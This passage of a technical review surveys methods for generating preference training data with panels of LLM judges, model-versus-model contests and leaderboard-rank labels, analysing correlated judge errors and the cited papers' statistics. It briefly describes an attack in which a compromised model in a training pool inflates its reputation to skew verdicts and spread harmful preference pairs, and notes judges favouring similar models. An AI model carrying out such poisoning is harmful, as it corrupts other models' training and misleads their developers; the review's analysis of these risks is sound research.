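| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
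| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

Random choice assumes more independence than human test-takers would show, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to include tempting wrong options. But pooling requires models that make different mistakes, and these figures show that models often pick the same wrong option.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, on Hugging Face, for architecture and size. This is a problem for developers who build a panel in the obvious way, by taking the strongest model from each company.

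Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on about 1.3%. If they instead agree on 80%, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical.

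Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. They warn that this could undermine juries of models. (They also found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which matters when testing a student.)

In another experiment, they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from the smaller model's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they accounted for the difference in accuracy. A developer choosing judges should therefore compare the judges' mistakes with those of the model being trained, as well as with one another's.

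Those two studies mostly measure how models answer questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models as a panel of judges. The models came from seven families and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth dataset was RewardBench.

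To estimate how many independent opinions the panel contained, Kohli recorded each judge's mistakes as a list of ones and zeros and calculated the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ between the lists. For $k$ judges, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

With no correlation, nine judges count as nine votes. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

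| Dataset | Panel's majority | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Asking the judges to reason before answering, as MoAA's proposers do, made their mistakes more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

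Part of this may come from the answer key. In the three sentence datasets, the correct label is the one most of 100 people chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. When nine models give the same wrong label to an ambiguous sentence, they may just share a reasonable reading of it. But RewardBench has fixed labels and gave the lowest number of effective votes, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

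A developer also can't fairly be expected to know the best single judge in advance, since finding it takes labelled examples. Kohli points out that an earlier study in favour of juries compared them with the *average* judge, which a panel usually beats. The estimate of effective votes stabilises after about 200 items, so a developer could label 200 comparisons to find out which judge is best and how much the others add.

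Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest how much the problem depends on the task. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but when 15 models choose from a few options, one will often be right by chance. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that the models collectively have the knowledge than the paper suggests.

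*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a much lower average correlation, 0.174, between the errors of its untrained judges. By Kohli's formula, nine judges with that correlation would count as 3.8 independent votes. Further training on preferences barely changed the correlation, which was 0.168 after DPO, a difference within the noise, and 0.153 after GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

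### Leaving the hard cases to people

A panel can still be useful if disagreement among its judges predicts its errors. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When any judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. A developer who kept only the unanimous verdicts would have much cleaner labels but lose about two-thirds of the data. For preference pairs, that loss is often acceptable because the student can answer more prompts to replace the discarded pairs.

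*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used this approach to clean its own preference data. Two judge models scored each pair from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as whether the chosen answer was correct, and either approved or rejected it. The researchers kept a pair if both judges approved it and all eight scores were at least 3. They discarded it if both judges rejected it or gave any score of 1. They sent the pair to a person if the judges disagreed about keeping it.

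This rule doesn't define how much disagreement is too much. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) provides a way to set the limit with a statistical guarantee, though it uses one judge's confidence instead of a vote among models. The developer first collects a few hundred pairs with human labels. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence on each pair, and the developer looks for the lowest confidence at which the judge's verdicts are still reliable enough.

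Suppose the target is 90% agreement with people. At some threshold, the judge is confident about 200 of the labelled pairs and disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. That figure could be too low by chance, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with 90% confidence. Here the limit is just under 9%, so the threshold passes because the target allows 10% disagreement. With 16 disagreements, the limit would be about 11%, and the developer would have to require more confidence from the judge.

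A judge's stated confidence is usually too high to be a good basis for deciding whether to accept its verdict. Jung and colleagues had the judge imitate five annotators, each represented by a few example verdicts, and used the agreement among the imitations as the confidence score. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy on AlpacaEval from about 22 points to under 10. When a cheap model wasn't confident enough, they passed the pair of answers to a stronger one, and if no model was confident enough, they left the pair unjudged.

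On a set of Chatbot Arena conversations, this system judged 79.1% of the pairs and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. GPT-4 almost never reached that level when it had to judge every pair. On summaries with a 90% target, the system judged 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. The judges are now old, but the method works with any model. Its guarantee covers agreement with human preferences, so a false detail that people tend to miss would still get through. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the labelled ones, which may not hold as a student model trains and its answers change.

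Abstaining when the judges disagree can't remove the mistakes they all share. All nine judges gave the same wrong label on 29 of Kohli's 319 unanimous items, and this rule would have accepted every one. Developers should therefore have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

### Searching for comparisons that split the judges

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train language models to produce disagreements instead of waiting for them to occur. Their judges are five preference models, small networks that take a prompt and two answers and return the probability that the first answer is better. They train each one on a separate share of UltraFeedback, which they first relabel with a language model they call the oracle. The oracle stands in for human preferences throughout.

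The measure of disagreement is the variance of the five models' probabilities. If the models return 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the variance is 0.078. If all five return 0.55, the variance is zero, even though every model is very uncertain.

On 37,614 comparisons outside the training data, higher variance predicted mistakes moderately well. The five models' average prediction matched the oracle 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen mistake had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

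Based on these figures, spending a limited budget for human labels on the most disputed tenth would catch about a sixth of the mistakes and reduce the overall error rate from 24.3% to about 20%.

The search for new disagreements is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A language model called the Leader answers a prompt $x$ with $y$. A second model, the Follower, reads both and writes an alternative $y'$. The Follower tries to make the judges disagree about the two answers, and the Leader tries to prevent this:

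$$\min_{\text{Leader}}\ \max_{\text{Follower}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(x, y, y')\big]$$

A penalty keeps both models close to their starting points so they still write sensible answers. The Leader has to learn too, because a Follower facing a fixed opponent could exploit the opponent's quirks instead of writing useful answers. In a separate test, the Follower trained against a changing Leader followed instructions better.

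Formenti and colleagues flagged any comparison whose variance would have put it in the top tenth before training. Training raised the share of flagged comparisons from 10.0% to 33.7%. The oracle then labeled 1,600 comparisons from the trained models and 1,600 from the untrained ones. The share that was both flagged and wrongly judged rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

Whether that is a better way to find the judges' mistakes depends on whether generated text or human labels are scarcer. The judges were wrong on 29.7% of the flagged comparisons from the trained models, and the same figures imply roughly 44% for the untrained models. Across all comparisons, flagged or not, they were wrong on 19.4% for the trained models and 34.3% for the untrained ones. A developer who can generate text cheaply but has to pay for each human label would find more mistakes per label by flagging comparisons from the untrained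 models.

Formenti and colleagues used small models, and they haven't yet shown that correcting the mistakes they find makes the judges more reliable. They also acknowledge that all five judges may agree on the wrong answer. The Follower gets no reward when the judges agree, so it has no incentive to find those cases.

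## Collecting training data from contests between models

MoAA's preference pairs compare the student's own answers, so the chosen answer is never better than the student's best attempt. A contest against other models removes that limit. The developer gives the same prompt to the student and to several stronger models, has a judge model score the answers, and trains the student on the prompts where it lost.

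*Arena Learning* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Microsoft and Tsinghua University that collects training data from contests between models, imitating Chatbot Arena without human voters. The paper's models date from 2023 and 2024, but its experiments separate the effects of the judge, the opponents and the repeated rounds unusually well.

### One round of Arena Learning

Luo and colleagues took prompts from open datasets and removed toxic, duplicate and non-English ones, along with any that closely resembled questions in the benchmarks they planned to use. That left 276,000 prompts, which they split at random into nine parts of about 30,000. The main model they trained was Mistral-7B, a base model that they first fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary chat conversations. Its opponents were Command R+, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat and the much smaller OpenChat-3.5. Llama 3 70B Instruct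 was the judge.

Each round uses three of the nine parts:

1. **SFT.** All four models answer each prompt in the first part. The judge reads the answers two at a time, in both orders, and gives each a score from 1 to 10. Where the student loses, the winner's answer becomes its training target.
2. **DPO.** The fine-tuned student enters new contests on the second part. Winning answers become the chosen ones and losing answers the rejected ones.
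3. **PPO.** The student competes again on the third part, and the resulting pairs train a reward model. The student then trains against that model's scores with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method.

The improved student starts the next round with three new parts, and the data from earlier rounds stay in the training set. Four models make six pairs per prompt, and judging each pair in both orders gives 12 verdicts. Luo and colleagues estimate that 16 GPUs can generate and judge a million contests in nine days, while Chatbot Arena took about a year to collect a million votes.

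The student's opponents wrote most of the chosen answers in the DPO pairs, unlike in MoAA's. The student wrote only 1,100 of the 19,300 in the first round and still only 2,300 of the 16,800 in the third. Wang and colleagues found that pairs written by other models helped their student less than pairs it had written itself, so this stage may have helped less than it could have.

### Three rounds of training

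To measure progress, Luo and colleagues built WizardArena, a test with 2,000 prompts, half chosen for variety and half for difficulty. The Llama judge compares the models' answers in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the verdicts into Elo ratings. The resulting order of models had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Chatbot Arena's English leaderboard, compared with 0.90 for Arena-Hard and 0.79 for MT-Bench.

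| 7B student | WizardArena Elo | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contests | 871 | 5.2 | 8.2 | 6.41 | 54.43 |
| After round 1 | 1214 | 19.8 | 25.1 | 7.74 | 61.50 |
| After round 2 | 1246 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 7.98 | 63.96 |
| After round 3 | 1274 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 8.16 | 65.74 |

The gain of 403 Elo points looks bigger than it is, because WizardArena rates models further apart than Chatbot Arena does. The student began just below Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 894 points on WizardArena, and finished level with Starling-LM-7B-Beta, which has 1272. Those two models are 378 points apart on WizardArena but only 99 apart on Chatbot Arena. By the Elo formula, Starling would win 90% of contests between them with a 378-point gap, but 64% with a 99-point gap. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it can't reveal this difference in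 scale.

### Which losses to train on

Luo and colleagues discarded contests in which the gap between the judge's two scores fell below a threshold. They did so because if the judge gives the student 7 and Command R+ 8, the difference may be noise, but if it gives them 3 and 8, the student probably has something to learn.

They tried thresholds from 0 to 5 in the first round. For SFT the best was 3, which cut the data from 30,000 prompts to 14,600 and raised the student's Elo by 70 points, from 1047 to 1117. For DPO the best was 2, which raised Elo from 1165 to 1187. But in another experiment, a student trained on 30,000 unselected examples scored 1079, and using that as the baseline would reduce the SFT gain to 38 points. The paper doesn't explain why this score differs from 1047.

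The student lost less often as it improved, so fewer prompts passed the SFT threshold. Luo and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1 in the second and third rounds, but the number of prompts that passed still fell to 11,300 and then 7,800. The remaining prompts were harder, and a growing share of them involved coding, maths and reasoning. Cui and colleagues found a GPT-4 judge least reliable in these subjects, so the later rounds depended more on its least reliable verdicts.

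Luo and colleagues also compared contests with other ways of choosing 10,000 training examples. The student scored 1108 with examples chosen by contest, 1096 with examples chosen for their complex instructions (the best alternative), and 1072 with a random sample. It had started at 871, so the random sample raised its score by 201 points, and choosing by contest added only 36 more. Luo and colleagues don't make clear whose answers the random sample contained, so those 36 points could reflect better answers as well as better-chosen prompts.

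### Which opponents to use

In the next experiment, the prompts stayed the same and only the opponents changed.

| Contests used for SFT | WizardArena Elo |
|---|---|
| Student against OpenChat-3.5 | 924 |
| Student against Qwen1.5-72B | 1015 |
| Student against Command R+ | 1028 |
| Student against one of the three, each on a third of the prompts | 1046 |
| Every pair among the student, Qwen and Command R+ | 1095 |
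| Every pair among the student and all three opponents | 1117 |

A student trained on contests with three opponents scored 89 points higher than one trained on contests with the best single opponent. Dividing the prompts among the three opponents, which requires no extra contests, accounts for 18 of those points. The other 71 came from having every opponent answer every prompt, which lets the judge pick the best of several answers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from ordinary selection, much like choosing the best of five answers with a reward model.

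OpenChat was a poor opponent on its own but still added 22 points as the third opponent. It supplied about 15% of the first round's training answers, presumably on prompts where the two larger models did badly.

Stronger opponents helped further. When GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and WizardLM-2-8x22B replaced the original three, the student reached 1266 after one round, almost as high as the 1274 it reached after three rounds with the weaker opponents. Its MT-Bench score was 7.89, compared with 8.16 after those three rounds.

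### Did the judge favour its own student?

Llama 3 70B both selected the training data and produced the Elo ratings. If its judgments favor long answers or confident wording, the student would learn to write that way and then score well for it. Luo and colleagues also used WizardArena to choose opponents and to pick the best version of the student, which could raise the ratings a little more.

They checked the judge by having GPT-4 rate the same contests, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99. However, the check covered 17 other models and left out the ones they trained, which are the only models that could have learned to produce the kind of answers Llama rates highly.

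The other chat benchmarks are more reassuring because they use different judges. The Llama judge had rated the student and Starling equally, but on Arena-Hard the student scored 31.5 and Starling 23.0. If Llama were more biased toward the student than other judges, a different judge should have scored the student lower relative to Starling. These results don't rule out a bias shared by all language models used as judges.

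The student also improved on tests with known answers, which don't rely on a judge, so it must have learned more than how to produce answers a judge prefers. It gained 11 points on MMLU and improved from 54.7 to 64.6 on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 49.2 to 57.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from new knowledge. Luo and colleagues measure the gains against a student they had fine-tuned on only 10,000 conversations, and they do not report the base model's scores. The fine-tuning may have made the model worse at these tests, in which case the contests partly restored what it already knew.

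The results for their larger student, Mixtral-8x22B, give some reason for doubt. They trained it in the same way, with GPT-4o among its opponents, and it scored 64.3 on Arena-Hard, while Mistral's own chat version scored only 36.4. But it scored lower than Mistral's version on MMLU (73.8 against 77.8) and on the three other tests with known answers.

### Why the first round mattered most

Luo and colleagues call the cycle a "data flywheel", a term for a process that keeps producing better data as the model improves, but on their own test the gains shrank quickly. The first round produced 343 of the 403 Elo points, and the next two added 32 and 28. The gains shrank less on Arena-Hard, where the three rounds added 14.6, 6.5 and 5.2 points.

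Most of the first round's gain came from copying the winners' answers through SFT, which raised the Elo by 246 points. DPO then added 70 points and PPO another 27. A student trained on only 10,000 conversations can gain a lot from much larger models' answers, whoever selects them.

The later rounds also brought in new prompts, so their gains may have come from more data rather than repeating the cycle. Training one student on all nine parts in a single round would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report that experiment. A developer who copies the method should expect most of the benefit from one round with good opponents, and check whether a second round improves the model enough to justify the extra work.

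### Sparta: the competitors become the judges

*WarriorCoder* (2024) has two of five open coding models compete at a time while the other three judge, so it doesn't need a judge from outside the contest, as Arena Learning does. A separate student model is then trained on the winners' answers.

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Sparta Alignment*, remove the separate student as well. Every model in their pool competes, judges and learns. They started with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data, and ran eight rounds of 1,000 prompts each.

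For each prompt, the system picks one model at random and then an opponent. With probability 0.6 the opponent is also random, and otherwise it is one of the five models closest in reputation, a score that rises and falls with a model's results. The remaining eight models each grade both answers out of ten. If judge $k$ has reputation $R_k$ and gives model $i$'s answer a grade of $s_i^{(k)}$, the answer's overall grade is

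$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{\sum_k R_k\, s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}$$

The higher-graded answer becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair. At the end of the round, all ten models train with DPO on all the pairs.

| Test | Scored by | Best starting model | Best rival method | Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | Gemini 1.5 Flash, out of 10 | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| COM², commonsense reasoning | Gemini 1.5 Flash, out of 10 | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
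| MedQA, medical exam questions | known answers | 59.9% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K, school maths | known answers | 77.8% | 78.5% | 81.3% |
| MATH, hardest problems | known answers | 19.9% | 21.0% | 21.2% |
| Knowledge Crosswords | known answers | 55.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% |

The rival methods each train a single model, mostly on its own answers and judgments. Jiang and colleagues report that their method had the best result, or tied for it, on 10 of 12 tests. The largest gains were on the two tests graded by a language model. On the tests with known answers, the gain over the best starting model ranged from zero to 6.3 points.

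Those gains are still notable because no model outside the pool supplied an answer or a judgment during training. But the method still needs labels to select a final model. Ten models and eight rounds produce 80 candidates, and Jiang and colleagues chose the best one for each test using a separate validation set, usually with several hundred examples. A developer with no labelled examples would have to choose by reputation, which is a poor guide.

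### How reputation changes

After a contest between models $i$ and $j$, the reputation of model $i$ changes as follows:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + \kappa\,(\bar{s}_i - \bar{s}_j)\,\tanh(\sigma_i)\,\max\big(|\Phi(z_i) - \Phi(z_j)|,\ \epsilon\big), \qquad z_i = \frac{R_i - R_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the two overall grades, so a clear win changes the reputation more than a narrow one. $\sigma_i$ measures how much the model's reputation has changed recently, so a stable reputation changes slowly, and $\tanh$ keeps this effect below 1. $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the reputation gap into a probability of winning. The constant $\kappa$ sets the overall size of the change, and $\epsilon$ is a small minimum.

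Since $z_j$ is always $-z_i$, the last term depends only on the size of the reputation gap and is the same whichever model wins. The rule therefore doesn't give a larger reward for beating a stronger opponent, although Jiang and colleagues write that it does, as in Elo. If the two reputations are 110 and 100, both values of $\sigma$ are 5, and $\kappa$ is 1, either model gains about 1.7 for winning by 2 grade points. Under Elo, with a 100-point gap, the favourite gains 36% of the maximum for winning, while the underdog gains 64%.

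Over many contests, an Elo rating levels off once a model wins about as often as expected. Under Sparta's rule, a favourite keeps gaining at nearly the full rate from expected wins, while a contest between equals changes almost nothing. A model that gets ahead early can therefore build a large lead and gain more weight in later verdicts.

### How a popular error can gain weight

Suppose one model answers the pasta question correctly and another adds the false figure of 80°C. Three judges grade the answers:

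| Judge | Reputation | Answer with the false 80°C | Plain correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 110 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 70 | 4 | 8 |
| Simple average | | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Weighted by reputation | | 7.8 | 7.2 |

The answers tie when all votes have equal weight. When votes are weighted by reputation, the false answer wins because the judge that detected the error has the least weight. The model that wrote the false answer then gains reputation, so its grades count for more in later contests. All the models also train on the pair, which makes each of them more likely to repeat the error and to grade it highly in other models' answers.

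Weighting by reputation assumes that models with good reputations have good judgment. Jiang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.21 between a model's reputation and its measured performance, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the variation. Performance here means answering questions, which is an imperfect guide to how well a model judges.

Another rule makes it harder for a dissenting judge to recover. From the second round onwards, the system reduces the weight of one more low-ranked judge each round and never restores it. Under the published formula, the model ranked last at the start of this process gets a weight of zero. On at least some tests, the model that finished best had not started as the best, so early rank is a weak reason to reduce a judge's weight permanently.

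The judges also had a bias that reputation can't correct. Jiang and colleagues observed that when two answers reached the same result, the judges consistently marked down the shorter one. In several of their published medical examples, both answers give the same option, and the label depends on how complete or well organised the explanation is. Such a pair can teach a model about presentation, but not which option is right.

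Removing the reputation updates lowered the Alpaca grade from 7.12 to 6.17 and GSM8K accuracy from 81.3% to 76.5%. This is good evidence that reputation helps somewhere in the system, but reputation also determines which models compete against each other, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect on the votes.

A more varied pool also helped, with ten different models doing 18.5% better on average than ten copies of one model across three tests. The models in Sparta's main pool still have a common base, which makes shared errors more likely, and their answers became more alike with each round. Jiang and colleagues accept that this may limit how long the improvement can last. They also warn that a model with a social bias could gain reputation and spread the bias to the others.

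### Choosing the prompts as well as the opponents

Sparta draws its prompts at random, so some of its contests use questions that every model answers well or every model gets wrong. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps Sparta's reputation rule but makes a prompt more likely to be drawn again if its last contest was informative. 20% of the draws remain uniform so that every prompt can still be drawn.

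A contest counts as informative mainly when the gap between the two grades is close to a target. The target starts at 60% of the grading scale, about 5.4 points, and shrinks to 15%, about 1.4 points, because clear differences are easier to learn from at first and a stronger model needs finer ones. Arena Learning lowered its threshold from 3 to 1 as its student improved, for much the same reason.

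Hahn and colleagues tested three pools of models, including one of general models released in 2025 and 2026 or shortly before, on 12 benchmarks. Their best version scored on average 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2% higher than Sparta in the three pools, respectively. But that version trains with GRPO, while Sparta uses DPO. When the new system also used DPO, it scored 4.6% higher than Sparta in the first pool, 1.3% higher in the second and 0.5% lower in the third. Much of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from using GRPO.

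The prompt selection also had little time to take effect. In the run that Hahn and colleagues examine most closely, it stayed nearly uniform for the first five of eight rounds. By the end, the five most favoured prompts were only about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling.

The results on questions with known answers are more encouraging. In the first pool, accuracy was 87.7% on MATH, compared with 82.0% for Sparta, and 81.6% on HumanEval programming problems, compared with 71.9%. Contests judged by other models can evidently produce students that get more answers right, at least in subjects where the judges can recognise good reasoning.

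Hahn and colleagues warn that an attacker who controls one model in the pool could raise its reputation, use the extra weight to skew verdicts, and feed harmful preference pairs to all the other models. Giving less weight to judges with low reputations offers some protection, but it fails once the attacker's model has a high reputation. In the pool of four general models, only two are left to judge each contest, so the attacker's model would have a large share of the vote when it was a judge.

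### Learning from wins without copying the opponent

*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) trains a single student, Qwen2.5-7B, to beat its opponents' answers rather than reproduce them. The student writes several answers to a prompt, and a Qwen3-14B judge compares each with a stored answer from an opponent. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0. GRPO then makes the winning answers more likely and the losing ones less likely.

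If all the answers win or all of them lose, the student learns nothing from that prompt, so it needs opponents near its own level. The system chooses opponent $M_k$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|R_{\text{student}} - R_k|}{T}\right)$$

where $R$ is an Elo rating and $T$ controls how strongly the system prefers close opponents. The student starts at 1350 and its three opponents at 1400, 1700 and 2000. With $T=200$, the setting that worked best, it meets them about 79%, 18% and 4% of the time. As its rating rises, it meets the stronger ones more often.

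After 500 training steps, the student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.6% to 38.0%. A student trained on ordinary reward-model scores reached 37.4%, and the best of three students trained against a single fixed opponent reached 35.8%. The first student's MT-Bench score fell slightly, from 7.84 to 7.82. Zhao and colleagues blame an opponent that "degraded", but the opponents' answers were written in advance and never changed. They report no results on tests whose questions have known correct answers.

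Their check of the judge is more useful. They had experts rate 1,086 pieces of creative writing from 1 to 5, and asked Qwen3-14B to grade the same pieces. Its grades were almost unrelated to the experts', explaining 0.3% of the variation. When it compared two pieces directly, it agreed with the experts 55% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The poor grading is a problem for Sparta, whose smaller judges also grade each answer separately, although creative writing is especially hard to judge.

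Zhao and colleagues also trained the student against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model about a fifth of its size. After 300 steps, the student's length-corrected win rate was 37.5%, compared with 35.0% when its opponents became stronger as it improved. With the small opponent, the rate fell to 35.7% by step 500, still above its starting value. The student probably could not have learned much by imitating the small model's answers, but training to beat them still helped.

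## Labelling preference pairs by the rank of the model that wrote them

Panels and contests both need a model to read the answers to decide which one to prefer. The cheapest method skips this step. A developer picks two models of known rank and has each answer every prompt. The developer then labels the higher-ranked model's answer as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains the student on the pairs with DPO.

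The rank can come from a leaderboard or a set of benchmarks. Within one model family, models are often ranked by size instead, since a 3-billion-parameter model usually beats a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Nobody checks whether the order holds on a particular prompt. If Model B ranks above Model A, B's answer to the pasta question is labelled chosen, even though it contains the false figure of 80°C, and A's correct answer is labelled rejected.

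### How often voters would agree with the label

The Elo formula converts the gap between two models' ratings into the share of labels that voters would agree with. Suppose a leaderboard from mid-2024 puts GPT-4o 39 points above Llama 3 70B and 257 points above Mistral 7B. For a third pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) quotes March 2025 Arena scores of 1176 and 1103.

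| Chosen over rejected | Elo gap | Labels voters would agree with | Right minus wrong labels per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o over Llama 3 70B | 39 | 56% | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B over Llama 3.2 3B | 73 | 60% | 21 |
| GPT-4o over Mistral 7B | 257 | 81% | 63 |

Wrong labels push the student in the opposite direction from right ones, so they partly cancel each other out. If the wrong labels were random, the model pair with the 39-point gap would need roughly 30 times as many prompts as the pair with the 257-point gap to give an equally clear signal. A developer who uses the top two models on a leaderboard gets labels close to the worst this method can produce.

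A label is "right" here only in the sense that voters would have agreed with it. The wrong labels aren't random, because a model that ranks lower overall may still be better at a whole class of prompts.

### What an overall rank leaves out

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, measured how much the order of models changes from one prompt to the next. They took small language models, replaced the output layer with one that returns a strength for each ranked model, and trained them on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. For a prompt $z$, the predicted chance that model $a$ beats model $b$ is

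$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid z) = \sigma\big(\theta_a(z) - \theta_b(z)\big)$$

An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which the strengths $\theta$ are the same for every prompt.

They tested both versions on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The overall leaderboard predicted these votes better than a constant guess, and the prompt-specific strengths improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. For instance, the trained model predicted that o1-mini would be much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. A developer who labels every o1-mini answer as chosen would get good labels for the arithmetic and mostly reversed ones for the stories.

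Splitting the votes by subject is a slow way to fix this. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. Only 0.6% of visitors' prompts are about SQL, so the site would have to collect about a million votes. The trained model can estimate a category's ranking from 100 to 250 of its prompts, with no new votes.

A developer could use such a model to label pairs, or to discard prompts on which the predicted gap is small. Frick and colleagues used it for evaluation and for routing each prompt to the model most likely to win it. Their best router scored 1389 on Arena in January 2025, against 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose. The benefit was much smaller on LiveBench, a benchmark with checkable answers, where the top router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2. Better predictions of voters' preferences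 would probably make rank labels match those preferences more closely, without making the labels much better at identifying correct answers.

### Selecting prompts where the expected order holds

In *CROWDSELECT*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts on which larger models write better answers. They used a public dataset in which 19 models answer each prompt and reward models score the answers. Their "stability" measure is the rank correlation between model size and answer score within a model family, averaged over several families. If the small, medium and large models in a family score 5, 7 and 9 on a prompt, the correlation is 1. Scores of 7, 5 and 9 give 0.5, and a fully reversed order gives −1.

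They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model on the best answer to each selected prompt. The model scored 5.09 on MT-Bench when trained on the most stable prompts and 4.68 when trained on the least stable. With a randomly picked answer to each prompt, the scores were 4.58 and 4.50, so selecting stable prompts helped little without also selecting the best answers.

These experiments used SFT, so they don't show how the measure would work for preference pairs. A size label should agree with the reward models more often on stable prompts, because the measure selects prompts for that agreement. But a developer who has already scored 19 answers to each prompt could use the scores as labels. The measure would save money only if the developer could learn from a small scored sample which *kinds* of prompt are stable.

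### The delta learning hypothesis

Noisy labels are one worry about this method. Another is that the chosen answers may be no better than what the student already writes, especially when the developer uses small, cheap models. Geng and colleagues argue that this needn't stop the student from improving. Their delta learning hypothesis says that there are preference pairs for which two conditions hold:

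1. The chosen answer is no better than the student's own, so SFT on it makes the student worse or at best doesn't help.
2. Preference training on the pair nevertheless makes the student better than the chosen answer.

The useful signal would then come from the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta). In a toy experiment with bold headings, which have little to do with quality, the student wrote far more headings than the chosen answers in its training pairs contained.

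A more realistic test used UltraFeedback without the answers from models that scored above 1100 in Arena, which included GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best remaining model was Vicuna-33B, with 1091. GPT-4's original scores still determined which answer in each pair was labelled as chosen, so this experiment tests training on pairs of weaker models' answers rather than labelling by model rank. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

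| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training the 8B model to copy the chosen answers lowered its average score by 7.8 points. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 24.9 to 8.9. DPO, which paired the same answers with worse ones, raised the average by 0.6 points and improved scores on six of the eight benchmarks.

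That gain is small, and it doesn't quite establish the second condition, because some of the chosen answers were probably better than the student's own. A 1091-point model would still win about 38% of contests against Llama 3.1 8B, and each chosen answer was the best of several.

### Preferring its own answers to a weaker model's

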